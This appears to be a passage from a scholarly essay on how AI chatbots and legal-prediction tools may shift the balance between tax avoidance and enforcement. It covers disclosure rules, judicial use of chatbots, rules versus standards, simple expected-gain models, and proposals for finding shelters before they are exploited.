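The taxpayer's own duty to report could fill part of this gap. British rules oblige advisers, "or sometimes the taxpayer", to inform HMRC, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. Hallmarks that describe what a scheme does can also apply regardless of who designed it. But a promoter knows the scheme well and can be expected to know the reporting rules, while a business owner may not realise that a chatbot's suggestion resembles a listed transaction.

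How much this matters depends on whether the model gives everybody the same scheme. Suppose 200 taxpayers each get a scheme from a chatbot, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. If the scheme is identical, there is about an 87% chance that the authority receives at least one report, which would expose the scheme for all 200. If the model designs a different scheme for each taxpayer, the authority would learn of only two schemes on average. A promoter has good reason to reuse a design that cost a lot to develop, but a model can produce variations with little extra work.

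Britain's recent measures concentrate on promoters. Under a policy that HMRC (2025) announced in November, HMRC can itself issue penalties for breaches of the disclosure rules instead of applying to the courts. It can also require businesses to stop supplying promoters with goods and services. These powers could be very effective against a firm that sells shelters, but they have no obvious target when a taxpayer obtains one privately from a general-purpose chatbot. Proposals to make strategies found by AI reportable are meant to address this problem.

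### Chatbots in *Snell* and *Deleon*

The best-known use of chatbots by an American judge was to interpret words, not to detect abuse. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the real case behind the trampoline dispute in Purushothama and colleagues' insurance experiments, one question was whether the contractor's work counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. He later asked for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" in *United States v. Deleon*, where the issue was whether the phrase covers a robber who keeps someone in place by pointing a gun.

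Newsom discussed the models' answers in concurring opinions, which give his own views and do not bind other courts. He reasoned that models train on writing ranging from novels to gossip columns, so they can help predict how ordinary people use words. In *Deleon* he described them as possible aids alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools. The insurance experiments showed that rewording a question about the meaning of words can change a model's answer.

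Even a perfectly reliable answer about what a word means would not settle an avoidance case. Newsom could describe the trampoline work in a few words and ask whether "landscaping" covered it, because nobody had disguised the work as something else. In a case like Patel's, a chatbot could give the judge an excellent definition of "insurance", but the judge would still have to find out who bore the risk, how the companies set their prices and where the money went. A definition would be even less useful in *Liberty Global*, because the dispute was not about whether Project Soy met the written conditions.

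The two questions overlap in *Gregory*, because an ordinary speaker might well say that moving shares through a six-day-old company is not a reorganization. But the transaction met the statutory definition, and a survey of how people use the word could not show whether the statute's purpose limited that definition.

Newsom's argument from training data is also weaker for questions of tax abuse. Millions of ordinary sentences are reasonable evidence of how people use "landscaping", but few people discuss why Congress treats a dividend differently from a sale. A model would have to learn that from statutes, committee reports and court decisions, which are a much smaller and more specialised body of writing.

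### Whether a model has decided an assessment

The official audits described here contain no case in which a language model's finding of abuse decided how much tax somebody owed. Such a case is unlikely at the IRS for now, because software usually helps choose whom to audit and people decide the result. But a language model could still influence an assessment. For example, an auditor might ask one to summarise a partnership agreement, accept its description of a payment as a loan, and never mention the model in the file.

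Outsiders would have trouble discovering such use. Tax files are confidential, and authorities keep their selection methods secret so that taxpayers can't arrange their returns to avoid an audit. TIGTA redacted parts of both its audit reports, including details of how some of the models work.

Successful avoidance is even harder to observe, because a shelter that nobody reports or audits leaves no public record, whether or not AI helped design it. The IRS estimates that partnerships, trusts and similar entities account for $42 billion a year in unreported income tax, but it acknowledges that the figure may be too low for partnerships because audits can miss sophisticated schemes. The known cases therefore can't show whether AI is already helping taxpayers more than tax authorities. A court challenge could provide better evidence of how much AI helps tax authorities if a judge ordered an authority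 to disclose its model's output and how far the auditor had relied on it.

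## Whether open-ended standards favour enforcement or avoidance

With so few observed cases, scholars have argued mostly from theory about whether AI will help tax authorities more than the people who avoid tax. The answer depends partly on how much of the law consists of standards. A model that finds gaps in wording directly threatens a rule, but it is less of a threat to an anti-abuse standard, which has no precise wording to satisfy. However, a vague standard deters people partly because they can't tell where a court will draw the line, and a model that predicts rulings could let planners stop just short of that line.

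### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) compared the two by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out the answers in advance. Standards typically cost more to use, because people deciding how to act, and judges afterwards, must work out what the standard requires. If a detailed rule costs $5 million more to draft than a standard but saves each user $500 in advice, the rule is cheaper overall once more than 10,000 people use it. On cost, rules therefore suit common events such as house sales, and standards suit rare ones such as forming a company that lasts six days.

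Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. AI could therefore remove much of the disadvantage of standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that better automated legal search makes standards more attractive because law could be flexible and still easy to discover.

When tax rates rise, people report less income, partly because they find ways to avoid the tax. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, argues that anti-avoidance doctrines such as economic substance weaken this response and so make the tax system more efficient. But the doctrines identify avoidance imperfectly, and taxpayers react to them in wasteful ways. For example, a company might keep a useless subsidiary running for a year to make a scheme look real.

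O'Reilly's *Economics and Economic Substance* rejects the economic case altogether. O'Reilly argues that a deal that is profitable only after tax does not necessarily waste resources, and sees no economic reason to expect that denying its tax benefits would reduce the harm that taxes do to the economy. O'Reilly thinks the usual definitions of economic substance look reverse-engineered. If that is right, a model can't derive the line between planning and abuse from economics and has to learn it from decided cases, which a planner's model can also learn from.

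### The expected gain from a doubtful scheme

Suppose a scheme saves an amount of tax B and costs C to plan. The tax authority audits it with probability a. After an audit, the taxpayer loses with probability p, and then repays B plus a penalty of f times B. The expected gain is the saving minus the expected repayment and the cost of planning:

B − a·p·(B + f·B) − C = B(1 − a·p·(1 + f)) − C

The table uses invented values for a and p. The penalty rates are the US rates for transactions without economic substance, which are 40% if the transaction is undisclosed and 20% if it is disclosed.

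| Situation | a | p | f | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scheme, few audits | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.888B − C |
| Weak scheme, better detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.328B − C |
| Better planning, better detection | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.58B − C |
| Weak scheme, disclosed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.136B − C |
| Sound planning, disclosed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.892B − C |

Better detection removes almost two-thirds of the gain from the weak scheme. If a planner then uses a model to redesign the scheme and lowers the chance of losing from 80% to 50%, the planner recovers a little under half of what better detection took away. Disclosure, by contrast, makes a weak scheme nearly worthless but barely affects a sound one.

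The cost of advice also matters. If B is $100,000 and advice costs $40,000, the weak scheme loses $7,200 on average under better detection, so a sensible taxpayer would not use it. If a chatbot cuts the cost of advice to $1,000, the same scheme gains $31,800 on average.

When audits are rare enough, the quality of the anti-abuse standard hardly matters. At an audit chance of 0.1%, which is above the IRS's recent rate for large partnerships, a taxpayer whose scheme was certain to lose in court would still keep 99.86% of the saving on average. The real risk for an aggressive scheme is higher, since auditors don't choose returns at random. The formula also leaves out interest, legal fees and damage to reputation, all of which discourage avoidance.

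### Stopping just short of the line

The effect of prediction is easiest to see when a taxpayer can choose how much to claim. Suppose a taxpayer could claim up to $100,000 in savings. A court will allow a claim up to some limit but deny the whole claim if it exceeds that limit. The taxpayer knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $40,000 and $100,000. An audit is certain, and the penalty is 40%.

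A taxpayer who cannot predict the limit exactly does best by claiming about $41,000, because every extra dollar risks the whole saving. One who could predict it perfectly would claim exactly the limit, which averages $70,000, and never pay a penalty. Perfect prediction would cost the government about $30,000 per taxpayer, even though the court's standard has not changed.

If the chance of an audit is only 10%, the uncertain taxpayer claims the full $100,000. A perfect prediction would change that claim only if the limit was above $86,000, so uncertainty protects revenue mainly when an audit is likely. As an authority detects more schemes, planners therefore have more to gain from predicting how a court would rule.

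The lost $30,000 is not obviously a harm. The court would have allowed those savings, so on one view the uncertainty was deterring lawful planning, and prediction only lets people claim what the law gives them. The objection to prediction is stronger if planners use it to change how a scheme looks, for instance by giving a shell company one employee.

Standards have some protection against this, because a judge can ask what the employee did all day. Predictions come from earlier cases, but a judge can respond to the scheme they helped design. Prediction also can't settle disagreement between judges. Before the ruling in *Liberty Global*, an accurate model might reasonably have given the company an even chance of winning. The company still wouldn't have known which judges would hear the appeal, and the cautious choice would still have been to claim less.

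A tax authority can use the same predictions to choose its cases, but this could backfire. If it audits only schemes that it has at least a 60% chance of defeating, planners will design schemes that it has only a 50% chance of defeating. Their risk of an audit will then fall along with their risk of losing in court. The authority could prevent this by also auditing some schemes below the 60% threshold at random.

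Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect prediction to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a broad goal, and machines would translate it into "micro-directives", a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every situation. Under this system, Evelyn Gregory would have asked about her plan in advance and learned that she would owe tax as if she had received a dividend.

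Micro-directives would greatly help honest taxpayers, but each one is a rule once somebody receives it. A planner could keep changing a scheme until the machine approved it by mistake. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of wrongful approval, 300 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The machine would also need a precise goal, and Congress has not supplied one for economic substance. The judges in *Liberty Global* disagreed about the goal itself when they disagreed about whether to fix a gap that Congress had left.

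### The case for avoiders

Avoiders can search for loopholes in private. The legal philosopher Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, expects machines that "take rules more seriously than their authors" to be able to find loopholes before lawyers do. The essay opens with model checkers, programs that use mathematical logic to verify software. Microsoft used one to catch bugs in Windows device drivers, such as those for printers and graphics cards, before they shipped. A legal version would search combinations of lawful steps for one that produces a result the drafters did not want.

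In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, the tax scholar Lawsky (2024) describes how such a search could become a business. Lawsky expects governments or private firms to translate much of tax law into executable code. Complexity now makes new shelters hard to find, but with such code, finding each one might cost almost nothing. A firm with such a tool would have a strong incentive to keep it secret. It could sell one shelter for years until the IRS shut it down, and then sell the next.

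However, searching the text does not reveal how a court would rule. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials* summarises an interview in which Shapiro warns that formal logic suits detailed regulations but can make answers to open-ended questions, such as negligence, look more precise than they are. Shapiro's company uses formal logic for benefits rules, so the warning runs against his commercial interest. Lawsky would likewise leave deliberately vague terms such as "gift" as blanks for the user to fill in. In the formula, the search lowers C but leaves p unknown. An adviser would still need a lawyer or a language model to identify which of a thousand schemes might survive in court.

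Avoiders can also make many attempts. *Can We Rely on Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that standards work best for rare conduct that courts can consider case by case. If many people each produce a plausible workaround, courts must judge each one on its merits while the conduct continues. Audit capacity is also limited, and Chaim (2023) argues that large American companies with the same shareholders are knowingly coordinating how much tax they avoid, to overwhelm the IRS. AI could have this effect without coordination. An authority that can audit 100 schemes has a 10% chance of reaching a given scheme if there are 1,000, but only a 2% chance if there are 5,000.

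Cheap advice spreads avoidance to people who could not previously afford it. *Can We Rely on Law* claims that countless areas of law work only because hiring lawyers to get round them costs too much. That is probably an exaggeration, since many people comply out of habit or conscience, but the $40,000 fee in the earlier example shows how cost can deter avoidance. Cheap advice also helps people comply, and Shapiro discusses both effects in TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code & the AI Power Shift* (2026). A shop owner who wants to stay out of trouble could ask a chatbot whether a scheme resembles one on the IRS's list, but this doesn't protect the treasury from owners who are willing to take the risk.

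Finally, legislatures are often slow to correct tax law. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier compares loopholes to security flaws in software, which companies can fix quickly, and asks what would happen if a machine-learning system searched the entire tax code for loopholes. The 2017 tax law, for example, unintentionally raised the tax on some military death benefits, and some bereaved families received unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed that this was an error, but Congress had not corrected it when Schneier wrote.

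Tax authorities can act faster than legislatures. The 2017 law also capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, and some taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bills in 2017. The IRS ruled before the end of that year that most of these early payments would not avoid it. But Schneier argues that if neither the tax authority nor the courts respond, a loophole can gradually become normal, and Congress or the IRS sometimes legalises it afterwards. If many new schemes appeared at once, it would be harder to respond to each one in time.

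### The case for enforcers

Courts apply a standard in hindsight, knowing how a scheme turned out, which gives enforcement an advantage over planners. The judges in *Liberty Global* could look at all four steps of Project Soy, whereas the advisers had to guess in 2018 how a court would see them years later. Enforcement loses this advantage if nobody examines the scheme before the legal deadline for an audit.

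Enforcers also have access to tax returns. One company's strange loss may look like bad luck, but the same loss on 300 returns suggests that somebody is selling a product that creates it. Avoiders, however, have information that a return may not include, such as the emails that explain the loss. *Can We Rely on Law* observes that regulators write their rules in public while the people they regulate change their behaviour in private.

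Accurate predictions from tax returns can also weaken deterrence. *Machine Learning and Deterrence* (Choi and three co-authors, 2026) uses an economic model to show that an algorithm can reduce both wrongful accusations and missed offenders and still weaken people's incentive to comply. The reason is statistical discrimination, or judging people by the group they belong to. Suppose an algorithm flags nearly every surgeon who owns an insurance company, because most such companies are abusive. Its flags would usually be right, but a surgeon would gain little by keeping the insurance genuine. An authority that wants to deter abuse needs a model that responds to what the taxpayer did, even if group membership predicts abuse well.

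A single ruling can close many schemes. If 1,000 taxpayers use the same plan and the authority wins a test case, the others will probably lose too. The IRS can then list the plan and require users to report it. If the ruling and the listing raise the chance of an audit to 90% and the chance of losing once audited to 95%, even a taxpayer who discloses and faces only the 20% penalty expects to lose 2.6% of B, the tax the plan would save, before planning costs.

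Lawsky's firm would respond by switching to a new scheme. A broad ruling could cover the new scheme too if the court described the abuse by its effect. The Tenth Circuit did roughly this when it defined the doctrine's scope by the benefits that Congress did not intend, but the ruling's critics object to that breadth.

The strongest advantage of a standard is that nobody has to amend it. In SocioHack, patches often failed because they banned the wording of a plan but left its mechanism available. *Can We Rely on Law* describes a similar problem in practice. American export controls came to cover companies that were at least 50% owned by a restricted firm, and exporters responded with shells that were 49.9% owned. The regulator then added "significant minority ownership", a warning sign with no exact threshold to stay under.

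Standards depend on judges being willing to apply them. Lawsky pointed out in 2024 that section 7701(o) did not require any court to use the economic substance doctrine, so a judge could find it irrelevant in every case. She therefore suggested that Congress consider a general anti-abuse rule that courts would have to apply. *Patel* and *Liberty Global* have since made judges less likely to refuse to apply the doctrine.

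The German project that Schneier quotes helps reconcile the two cases. Its members think the law is stable partly because of the courts and partly because exploitable gaps rarely surface, and they believe AI could make those gaps surface more often. If it does, the courts will have far more exploits to deal with, and their job may have been manageable because exploits were rare.

*Can We Rely on Law* concludes that regulators have overwhelming advantages if they use them, but that avoiders gain considerably if the legal system barely changes. This seems right for tax. A good standard makes a scheme much harder to defend, but only once an auditor has found it and a court has time to hear the case. Falling audit rates for partnerships suggest that the United States is currently closer to the conditions that favour avoiders.

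### Finding the shelters first

Governments could also use AI to close loopholes before anybody exploits them. Van Durme and colleagues proposed a system for this, Shelter Check, in 2022. It would try combinations of statutes, regulations, rulings and cases to find those that reduce tax. The IRS's audit models, by contrast, can find a strategy only after people have used it.

The proposal includes one search that would check a draft law, ruling or judgment against existing law before it took effect, and another that would look for strategies already hidden in existing law. The second search is much larger. If there are 100,000 legal authorities and a strategy combines two of them, checking one new authority means examining 100,000 pairs, while checking the existing ones against each other means examining almost 5 billion.

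Van Durme and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a 1974 IRS ruling that a company which exchanged its own stock for another company's stock had a basis of zero in the stock it received. A low basis normally hurts the taxpayer, because it makes the later gain larger. But another provision, section 956, taxed American companies when their foreign subsidiaries bought American property, and measured the tax by the property's basis.

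The accounting firm PwC combined the two. A foreign subsidiary gave a lot of cash and some of its own stock to a new American company in exchange for that company's stock. If the new stock had a basis of zero, there was no tax on bringing the cash to America. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light. A search in 1974 could have shown the IRS that it should limit the ruling or not issue it.

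This use of AI largely avoids the need for substance-over-form judgment. Van Durme and colleagues want to find permissible planning as well as abuse, because both cost the treasury money. In *Summa Holdings*, a family's export business paid deductible commissions to a tax-exempt export company owned by retirement accounts whose growth was also tax-free. A search in 1997, when Congress created those accounts, could have exposed the combination. Congress could then have explicitly banned or allowed it instead of leaving courts to guess.

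Van Durme and colleagues acknowledge that the same tool would also be useful for tax avoidance. Advisers can afford the computing power for the larger search more easily than academics or the IRS. Benjamin Van Durme later said that a better-funded corporate effort could be progressing faster than his own team, according to Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*. To guard against such avoidance, the 2022 article proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools not available to the general public. It exempted public tools so that taxpayers would not have to report strategies found through ordinary legal research or spreadsheets.

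That exception now looks much too wide. The apparently new trust-fund strategy in the tests on real shelters came from o1, which ran inside ChatGPT, as TaxProf Blog notes. Anybody with a subscription could have used it, so the 2022 proposal would not have made the strategy reportable, although existing disclosure rules probably would. The proposal was aimed at a secret tool in a large accounting firm and did not allow for how soon a public chatbot could do some of the same work.

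Lawsky thinks that singling out computer-made tax shelters would fail. She discusses a ban, but her objections also apply to a duty to report. Using a computer to create a shelter is hard to define, since an adviser might only have used Excel, and even harder to prove. A duty to report schemes based on what they do would avoid both problems.

Lawsky would instead let the government generate shelters in order to ban them, and test bills before they become law. The 2017 tax law, for example, created a credit that in some circumstances depended on a person's earning less than an "exemption amount". The same law set that amount at zero for the same years, so nobody in those circumstances could have claimed the credit. The IRS corrected the mistake, but running the draft as code would have revealed it before Congress voted. Finding an unknown shelter is much harder, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues'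 results suggest that lawyers would have to discard many false leads.

### Notice, error and discretion

An authority that used a model to apply an anti-abuse standard to millions of returns would face objections about fairness, even if the model helped it collect more tax.

People need notice of what the law requires. A standard gives less notice than a rule, because a court supplies much of its content after the taxpayer has acted. If a secret model determines where the line is, even a careful reading of past cases may not help a taxpayer find it. Publishing the model would give honest taxpayers better notice, but would also let planners test schemes against it. The IRS's letter rulings, which are written answers to individual taxpayers about transactions they describe, suggest a compromise. Van Durme and colleagues counted more than 69,000 of them. A model could make such answers cheaper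 to produce, and the tax authority would know who was asking and how often.

Errors would also affect more people. Suppose a taxpayer with a genuine arrangement has a 10% chance of wrongly losing if audited. With a 40% penalty and a 10% audit chance, the expected cost is 1.4% of the tax saved. If the authority raises the audit chance to 60% for everybody, the cost rises to 8.4%. Raising the penalty to 150% would make the weak scheme in the table unprofitable under better detection, but an honest taxpayer who lost by mistake would pay it too. A model's mistakes may also be harder to notice than one auditor's, because the model repeats them in every similar file and the results look consistent.

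Automation moves discretion to the people who write the code, whom taxpayers may never be able to question. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail because code tends to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language. Even a fairly technical provision can force the programmer to choose between readings. Marks (2026) reviews Lawsky's newer article, *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, which encodes section 121, the provision on home sales whose two possible limits conflict. The programmer's easiest choice is to copy the reading on the IRS's forms. Because that reading usually favours the taxpayer, there may be nobody with the right to challenge it in court.

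Lawsky proposes publishing the code, with notes wherever a programmer resolved an ambiguity, and having Congress settle as many of these questions as possible while it drafts the law. This would work less well for a language model that applies an anti-abuse standard, because the model can use the vague words as they stand and nobody has to resolve them in code that others could inspect. Officials would still choose the prompt, the examples and the score at which a return goes to an auditor, and each of those choices can shift the line between planning and abuse without a change in the law.
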